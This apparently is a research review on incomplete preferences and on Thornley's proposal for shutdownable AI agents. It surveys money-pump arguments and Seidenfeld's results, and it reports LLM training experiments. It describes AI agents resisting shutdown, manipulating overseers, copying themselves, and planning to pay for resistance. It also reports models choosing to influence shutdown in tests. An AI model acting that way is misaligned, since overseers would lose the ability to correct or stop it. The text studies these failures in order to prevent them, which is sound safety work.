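John and David get a few chances to swap their current pizza for a random one, and either can veto a swap. John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. In the contract, John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The committee now has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

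The contract can be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose the committee starts with mushroom or anchovy, at even odds, and gets at most one offer. If it starts with mushroom, it has a 30% chance of being offered anchovy. If it starts with anchovy, it has a 60% chance of being offered pepperoni. When both members always give up their vetoes, the contract moves 15 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 30 points from anchovy to pepperoni. David gains 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 from the first change and loses 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 from the second, so he has no reason to sign.

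The solution is to randomize. If a coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto, only 15 points move from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is then as likely as it was without the contract. The net effect is to move 15 points from mushroom to pepperoni, and both members gain 0.15.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever a committee has a preferential gap. Once no gaps remain, the committee can sort its options into groups and rank every group, and numbering the groups in that order gives a utility function. They conclude that the committee has an incentive to keep making deals until it behaves as a single utility maximizer, and that any agent with incomplete preferences has the same incentive to complete them.

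Thornley replied in the comments that the loss comes from the short-sighted veto rule. Suppose the committee has mushroom and knows that it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. Under his policy, it would accept the anchovy without needing a contract, because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. A committee that can't see ahead won't notice what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

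The post admits that its members are oddly inconsistent, since they ignore the future when they trade but sign a contract for its sake. It suggests that a designer, evolution or a training process might set the preferences in advance. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might do this to a short-sighted agent, but a designer who wants gaps in the preferences could choose to keep them. The post also notes that far-sighted members might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of trading it to a vegetarian for sausage. Mushroom would then lose value as time ran out, so the contract would have to be a policy that responds to time and new information rather than a fixed ranking.

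Wentworth replied to Thornley that an agent can think ahead and still not know which offers it will get. The pizza numbers partly support this. Suppose that after swapping mushroom for anchovy, the committee has a chance *c* of being offered pepperoni. If it would accept the pepperoni, John expects 1 + 2*c* from swapping and 2 from keeping mushroom. When *c* is below 50%, the swap is worse for him, so Thornley's policy allows the committee to keep mushroom. In the one-offer example, looking ahead from the moment of the offer doesn't help. The contract helps because the members sign it before they know which pizza they will start with.

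A committee can get the same benefit by choosing a plan for every contingency at the start, as the amended version of Thornley's policy requires. But Wentworth and Lorell are then right about how it will carry out the plan. If the members agree on the probabilities and can randomize, any plan that can't be improved for one member without hurting the other maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The contract with the coin toss, for example, maximizes two thirds of David's utility plus one third of John's. Pepperoni and anchovy both score 7/3 on this measure, and mushroom scores 4/3.

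Still, the committee doesn't have to adopt these weights permanently. Other weights lead to plans that are just as efficient, and the committee could use them in a later decision that the first plan doesn't cover. To avoid the loss, it needs a plan but not complete preferences.

### Why pairwise preferences are not enough

Randomization also helps in a simpler case. Suppose one committee member values options A, B, and C at 1, 0, and 0.4, and the other values them at 0, 1, and 0.4. If the committee has C, the second member vetoes a swap to A and the first vetoes a swap to B, so comparing the options in pairs doesn't rule out C. But neither member ranks C first, so it isn't E-admissible, and both prefer a coin flip between A and B, which is worth 0.5 to each.

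The numbers come from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, where they are payoffs in two possible states. The agent thinks the probability of the first state is between 25% and 75%. If it ranks options by their lowest expected value, it must choose C, whose lowest is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for A and B. If it rules out an option only when a single other option beats it at every probability in that range, it may choose any of the three. Under E-admissibility, it may choose A or B.

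Pairwise comparison can rule out C here if the coin flip is added to the list of options, since both members prefer the flip to C. But pairwise preferences still leave out something about the agent. For example, C could instead have utility 0.6 for both members. A second committee could add a third member whose utilities are the average of theirs, which are 0.5 for A and B and 0.6 for C. The third member prefers one option to another whenever the original two both do, so the two committees have the same preferences between every pair of options, including lotteries. But C is E-admissible only for the second committee, because the third member ranks it first.

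This is why Seidenfeld thinks pairwise preferences are not enough. Two agents can agree on every pair and still differ in what they may choose from three options. In another example from Schervish and colleagues, the problem remains even when the agents can randomize. Three bets pay (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (1, 0, 0) and (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2) in three states. Two agents have the same pairwise preferences, but their sets of probabilities differ by the single point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which lies on the boundary of both sets. All three bets are worth 0.2 there, so the third bet is E-admissible for the agent whose set includes that point. It is not E-admissible for the other agent, although no mixture of the first two bets beats it at every probability in that agent's set.

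That second example depends on a single boundary point and would be hard to detect in practice. The case of the extra committee member is more serious for anyone who wants to learn an AI system's preferences by offering it two options at a time. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* credits his persistent criticism with leading its authors to work on choices that don't reduce to pairs, and finds that one of his examples might be used to argue for E-admissibility.

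A drawback of E-admissibility as a rule for groups, though, is that it excludes the coin flip in the original example, because each of the committee's two members would rather have its favourite for certain. Levi avoids this by requiring the set of members to be convex, which adds members with averaged utilities. For the member halfway between the original two, A, B and the coin flip tie for first. Averaging works here because the members differ only in their values.

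### Compromise between two Bayesians

Suppose instead that two members disagree about both the probability of an event and the utility of a prize. Both give the worst prize a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. A bet pays the disputed prize if the event happens and the worst prize otherwise. The first member gives the event a probability of 0.1 and the disputed prize a utility of 0.9, while the second gives the event 0.9 and the prize 0.1. Both value the bet at 0.09, so both prefer a 10% chance of the best prize and a 90% chance of the worst, which they value at 0.1. An agent with their average probability and average utility would value the bet at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it would choose the bet even though both members prefer the alternative.

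No other compromise does better. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved a general result of this kind in 1989, which the 1995 paper restates. It has these conditions:

- Each of two agents maximizes expected utility, with one probability function and one utility function that doesn't depend on the state.
- Their probability functions differ, and so do their utility functions, by more than a choice of scale.
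- There are two prizes that they rank in the same order.

In that case, the two agents are the only agents of this type who hold every strict preference they have in common. No agent of this type meets the stronger condition for a compromise, which is to prefer one option to another whenever one of the two agents prefers it and the other agrees or is indifferent.

Suppose a compromise agent gives the event probability *p* and the third prize utility *u*. Both members value the bet at exactly 0.09, so the compromise agent must too, or it would reverse one of their shared preferences about slightly better or worse gambles. So *pu* = 0.09. The members also agree on the value of a coin flip between the third prize for certain and a bet that pays the best prize if the event happens and the worst otherwise. Both value it at 0.5, so by the same argument *p* + *u* = 1. Together these equations give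 *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.09, so *p* must be 0.1 or 0.9, and in either case the compromise agent is identical to one of the two members.

The result also explains why the axioms of the 1995 theorem guarantee only that prizes have *almost* the same utility in every state. Suppose two members have different probabilities and value a prize at 0.1 and 0.4. They both prefer the prize to any chance of the best prize below 10%, and both prefer any chance above 40% to the prize. Now extend these shared preferences so that the prize is also strictly preferred to a chance of exactly 10%, and a chance of exactly 40% is strictly preferred to the prize. The first member is indifferent between the prize and the 10% chance, and the second is indifferent between the prize and the 40% chance, so neither fits the extended preferences. By the 1989 result, nobody else whose utilities are the same in every state fits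 them either, even though the extended preferences still satisfy all the axioms.

In *Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) also considered agents for whom a prize's value can vary with the state, and found that a Bayesian compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

One response is that the compromise shouldn't have to respect every shared preference. One member rejects the bet because they think the event is unlikely, and the other because they think the prize is poor. If they settled either disagreement, they might stop agreeing about the bet. Levi limits which shared preferences count, but Seidenfeld and colleagues are unwilling to do so. They assume that some differences remain even after the two members have talked.

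### Can a contract get around the 1989 result?

Wentworth and Lorell's argument assumes that the members agree on how likely each offer is. If they don't, the pizza contract can fail. Suppose David still thinks the chance of being offered pepperoni is 60%, but John thinks it is 10%. Under the contract, John gives up his veto with probability *a* and David gives up his with probability *b*. David gains only if *a* is greater than *b*, and John gains only if *b* is greater than 1.5*a*, so no contract of this type benefits both.

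The post mentions this problem but suggests that members with different beliefs could use bets or insurance instead. Suppose the two members from the last example will learn whether the event happened and must then choose between A, worth (1, 0), and B, worth (0, 1). A coin flip gives each member 0.5. They could instead agree to choose B if the event happens and A if it doesn't. Each member is 90% sure of winning, so each values the agreement at 0.9.

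Andrew Critch proved a general version of this in 2017, for an AI system that serves people with different beliefs. An efficient policy maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. After an observation, the policy multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to that observation. In the example, equal weights become 10% and 90% if the event happens, so the system chooses B. If the event doesn't happen, they become 90% and 10%, so it chooses A.

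Such a contract can therefore complete the committee's preferences while respecting everything the members agree on. The completed preferences also satisfy Independence, because a weighted sum of expected utilities does. The 1989 result does not rule out the merged agent, because no single probability function and fixed utility function describe it. An agent with a fixed utility function would choose the same option whether or not the event happened, unless it was indifferent between A and B. If it was indifferent, a small bonus on A would make it choose A in both cases, whereas the merged agent would still choose B after the event.

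One could describe the merged agent with utilities that vary by state, but its choices would not reveal what it believed. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that any probabilities will then fit its preferences, as long as they give zero probability to the same states.

None of this affects Wentworth and Lorell's contract when the members have the same beliefs, as they would in an AI system whose preferential gaps came only from its values. If the members also disagree about the facts, contracts can still remove the gaps, but the resulting agent's goals will depend on which members' predictions come true.

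## Incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI agents shutdownable

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell called their contract argument bad news for anyone hoping to make AI safer with incomplete preferences. Thornley hopes to do this by using preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem, which is the problem of building an AI agent that pursues goals capably but doesn't stop people from shutting it down. An agent can usually achieve more of its goal by running for longer, so it may have reason to hide its behaviour, manipulate its overseers or copy itself to another server. Thornley intends his proposal as a backstop that works even if developers have given the agent the wrong goals.

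### Why complete preferences get in the way

Suppose an agent has complete preferences and is indifferent between a short life and a long one. If either gets slightly better, the agent will prefer it. The agent may then resist shutdown to get the long life, or become useless by seeking shutdown to get the short one. Only exact indifference avoids both problems, and almost any change in circumstances ends it. Nate Soares and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in 2015, and Thornley proved another in 2024.

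One response is to keep the agent indifferent between carrying on and shutting down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes Stuart Armstrong's proposal to add a term to the utility function that keeps adjusting so that both options always have the same expected utility. Thornley objects that such an agent acts as if it were certain that shutdown will never come, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working. He would rather give up Completeness, which all the theorems assume.

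### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The 2025 version of the proposal is to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can have almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has none between trajectories of different lengths, however much one of them improves. The gap between Rome and Oslo is narrower, since a large enough bonus would presumably close it.

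Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because real actions only change the odds of each possible length of life. A competent agent gives every possible length some probability whatever it does, so it always chooses between lotteries over the same lengths. For these choices he derives a condition called Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent reliably chooses it, even if the other option makes a long life more likely.

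In one of his examples, an agent that only wants paperclips can spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will resist shutdown, but a neutral agent will allow it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting would, whether shutdown comes early or late.

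The derivation relies on the premise that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which ice cream flavour a spinning wheel picks won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents this, since such payments waste the user's money.

Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal, so Neutrality nearly always rules out resisting. The same reasoning applies to seeking shutdown. Thornley allows for exceptions. An agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch, or it might take surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. He expects that several off switches would easily prevent the first kind of case, and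 that any resistance in the second would be visible and use few resources.

Neutrality does not settle whether the agent should make long-term investments, so Thornley adds axioms to derive a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under Neutrality+, the agent calculates an option's expected utility given each possible shutdown time and adds these up, ignoring how likely each time is. Suppose taking a profit now yields $1 whether shutdown comes early or late, while investing yields nothing if it comes early and $3 if it comes late. The totals are $2 and $3, so the agent invests.

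This agent can be reckless, though. Suppose honest work earns $1 now and theft earns $2, and the agent will earn another $100 later if it is still running. It will steal even if theft raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99% and so cuts its expected earnings from $100 to $3. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

### Petersen's rule for avoiding money pumps

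The proposal also requires the agent's preferences to stay incomplete. If the gaps in them cost the agent money, it would have a reason to close them. Thornley argues in the 2025 paper that the agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Sami Petersen had already developed a version of this idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), using a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality.

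Under this rule, the agent considers the plans still open to it and drops any that is worse than another, along with any it considers exactly as good as a dropped plan. It may follow any remaining plan that no other plan beat at an earlier point. Like Thornley's original policy, the rule stops the agent from ending up with Rome minus a dollar after it has given up Rome. Because the agent compares whole plans, the rule also stops it from settling for Rome minus a dollar while it can still get Rome, which Thornley's policy did not.

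Petersen proved that agents following the rule never end up with a plan that was worse than another available one. Their preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. The proofs cover sophisticated agents, who predict their own later choices, and agents that make a new plan at every step. When chance events are involved, the result for agents that replan also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For resolute agents, the result follows directly because they stick to their plans.

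For sophisticated agents, Petersen uses Rabinowicz's method of breaking ties. He cites Rabinowicz's 1997 paper on Seidenfeld for the idea that an agent follows its plan unless it has "a positive reason for deviation", but he does not cite Seidenfeld. Seidenfeld is also missing from the reference lists of Thornley's 2025 paper and of Cullen and colleagues.

### Does choosing a plan close the gaps?

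A choice rule that avoids money pumps wouldn't help keep an agent shutdownable if it gradually made the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face, because the agent could have picked any plan that was acceptable at the start. Once it has started on a plan, an observer can predict its later choices, but that doesn't mean it preferred that plan to the other acceptable ones.

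Trammelling can occur when the agent discovers options it had never considered. Suppose it gives up Rome for Oslo, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers it Rome minus a dollar. It must keep Oslo, although it has no preference between the two. But if the new offer is Rome plus a dollar, it can choose either. More generally, suppose options fall into groups, and two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same group. Petersen proved that if no chance events are involved, the agent always remains free to choose between the best options of the different groups. For an agent that satisfies POST, the options of each length form a group, so it never becomes committed to one length over all the others.

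Wentworth objected in the comments that this defines the problem away. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at the first step. It might pick a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button, or one in which nobody does, and then defend that outcome against its operators, even though it could have picked the other plan.

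Petersen replied that it matters which plans are acceptable at the start, because an agent that finds several lengths acceptable doesn't mind shifting probability between them and might choose differently if it faced the same choice again. He added that his rule was never supposed to prevent resistance on its own, since Thornley's proposal has a separate principle for that. Wentworth then said his main question was whether the gaps would still show up in the agent's choices. Petersen admitted he had not yet worked out how an agent following both his rule and Thornley's principle would behave.

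The 2025 version of the proposal makes part of this dispute less important. Under Neutrality+, the agent has complete preferences between lotteries over the same trajectory lengths, and Thornley thinks these are the only choices it will face in deployment. So it doesn't matter if the agent appears to have complete preferences, as long as it still won't give anything up to delay shutdown. The proposal needs the preferential gaps to persist, even if the agent's choices don't reveal them, because they keep the agent neutral.

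However, the rule gives the agent no reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers one outcome to another will usually resist having that preference reversed, because it would then make choices it now dislikes. An agent with a gap between two outcomes has no such objection to acquiring a preference, since it finds either choice acceptable. In 2023, Thornley acknowledged that this is a serious limitation and suggested training agents not to modify their own preferences.

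### Plans that depend on the news

Jeremy Gillen argued that an agent facing many uncertain future trades must complete its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley answered that such an agent can predict its own later choices and treat each present option as a lottery over the results of those choices. In a 2024 exchange with the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan, Gillen gave an example that tests this reply.

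In one example, an agent has a 90% chance of getting good news and a 10% chance of getting bad news. It can then shut down or carry on, and carrying on is worth more after good news. It has no preference between shutting down and carrying on after either kind of news. If it tosses a coin whatever the news, it has a 50% chance of shutting down, a 45% chance of carrying on after good news, and a 5% chance of carrying on after bad news. It could instead commit to always shutting down after bad news and shutting down 44.4% of the time after good news. The chance of shutdown is still 50%, but the agent now carries on only after good news. The second plan is better if the agent carries on and no worse if it shuts down, so a neutral agent prefers it.

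Zhi-Xuan doubted that an agent should assign probabilities to its own future decisions, but noted that Thornley had discussed such cases under the name "managing the news". Gillen seems right about the example. Under every undominated plan that leaves both lengths possible, the agent shuts down after bad news. But its probability of continuing after good news can be anything above zero, so one of the two gaps remains.

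A neutral agent can also have reason to plan to resist shutdown, as in this version of an example from Thornley, with a small cost added. If a coin lands tails, the agent will earn $2 and shut down late. If it lands heads, the agent has an 80% chance of earning $2 and shutting down early, and a 20% chance of earning $5 and shutting down late. After heads, it could pay 10 cents to cut the chance of early shutdown to 20%. It will refuse, because paying leaves it 10 cents worse off whether it shuts down early or late. But before the toss, it favors a plan to pay if the coin lands heads. Given late shutdown, the plan raises its average earnings from $2.50 to about $3.29, because more of the late shutdowns now follow heads. Given early shutdown, the plan costs it only 10 cents.

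The coin toss mixes both options with the same third option, at the same probability, and reverses their ranking. The agent therefore violates Independence as well as Completeness. Changing the numbers can't avoid this, because POST, Neutrality and Independence are inconsistent. By POST, the paperclip agent has no preference between one paperclip with early shutdown and two with late shutdown. One lottery gives an 80% chance of the first option, and another gives an 80% chance of the second. In both, the remaining 20% is a coin toss between one paperclip with early shutdown and three with late shutdown. The two lotteries are equally good given early shutdown, but the first is better given late shutdown, so Neutrality requires the agent to prefer it, which violates Independence. Thornley assumes full Independence only for lotteries in which every outcome has the same length.

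Seidenfeld's criticism of agents without Independence therefore applies to this proposal, even though the proposal also gives up Completeness. If a 20-cent robot would resist shutdown for the agent after heads, a sophisticated neutral agent would buy it before the toss, as in the one-dollar exit. The agent could wait and resist shutdown itself for 10 cents, paying only if the coin landed heads, but it knows that it wouldn't.

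A resolute agent would save the money by carrying out its plan, so it would resist shutdown after heads. Thornley therefore can't both recommend resolute choice as a defence against money pumps and say that an agent which can't bind itself in advance won't resist once it learns the outcome. He could instead use the weaker policy of sticking to a plan only when the agent has no later preference for departing from it. This protects the gaps in its preferences without making it resist, but the agent may still buy the robot. Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because they use resources, but in his own example, although a robot that costs $1 isn't worth building, one that costs less than about 41 cents is.

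Petersen's theorems don't solve this problem. For choices under uncertainty, he represents the agent by a set of probability and value functions, much like the committees that Seidenfeld and colleagues studied. Each member of such a committee satisfies Independence. In the paperclip example, a member that assigned enough value to a long life would rank resisting shutdown above allowing it, so the committee would have no preference between the two. Preferential gaps alone don't make an agent neutral, and the extra premise that does takes the agent outside the class Petersen's results cover.

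### Training agents to be neutral

If money pumps did work against preferential gaps, Thornley would lose his argument that a capable agent has no reason to close them, but his derivation of Neutrality from POST would still hold. There are also two separate questions that only experiments can answer: whether training can instil POST, and whether the result carries over to new situations.

Thornley and four colleagues introduced a training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in a gridworld, a small board of squares on which the agent moves one step at a time. The agent plays the same board many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. On attempt number *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

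λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect at the current length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent chose the short one on its first two attempts, then on the third attempt the multiplier is 0.9 for the short one and about 1.11 for the long one. Since the agent can't remember what it did before, it can't take turns. The best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible either way.

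The 2024 agents learned to do this with a basic learning method on a single board. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks two lengths equally often. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. A score of 0.75 corresponds to picking one of two lengths about 79% of the time, rather than half the time.

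They also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. But as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes, this share is relative to the length of the agent's life. An agent that takes a coin worth 2 in a short life gets a full score, even if it could have had one worth 4 by living longer.

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of gridworlds. They then gave it the chance to raise its score by influencing a human overseer. It took that chance in 47% of cases, compared with 91% for a model trained on the ordinary reward. However, a model that had only learned to choose at random would also take it about 50% of the time.

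A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long run. On 500 new prompts, both models chose short and long runs about equally often and almost never picked the worse result. Before training, Qwen had chosen the long run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%.

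The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts with uncertain shutdown times, which had not appeared in training. In one, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, where it would score 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, where it would score 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but then each score drops by a point. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would refuse.

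| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% | 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, because both models ended up well below 50%. The results are the best evidence so far that training on POST leads to Neutrality. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and a model that acted on these probabilities would still do so about a quarter of the time.

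It is also less clear that Llama learned neutrality in particular. In a control test, influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, so a neutral agent should have done it. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama was reluctant. Llama may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which would be safe in these prompts but is not what the theory predicts. The models also chose only from written options that stated the shutdown times and their probabilities. The researchers plan to test agents that operate computers and websites, where an agent would have to work out how its actions affect shutdown.
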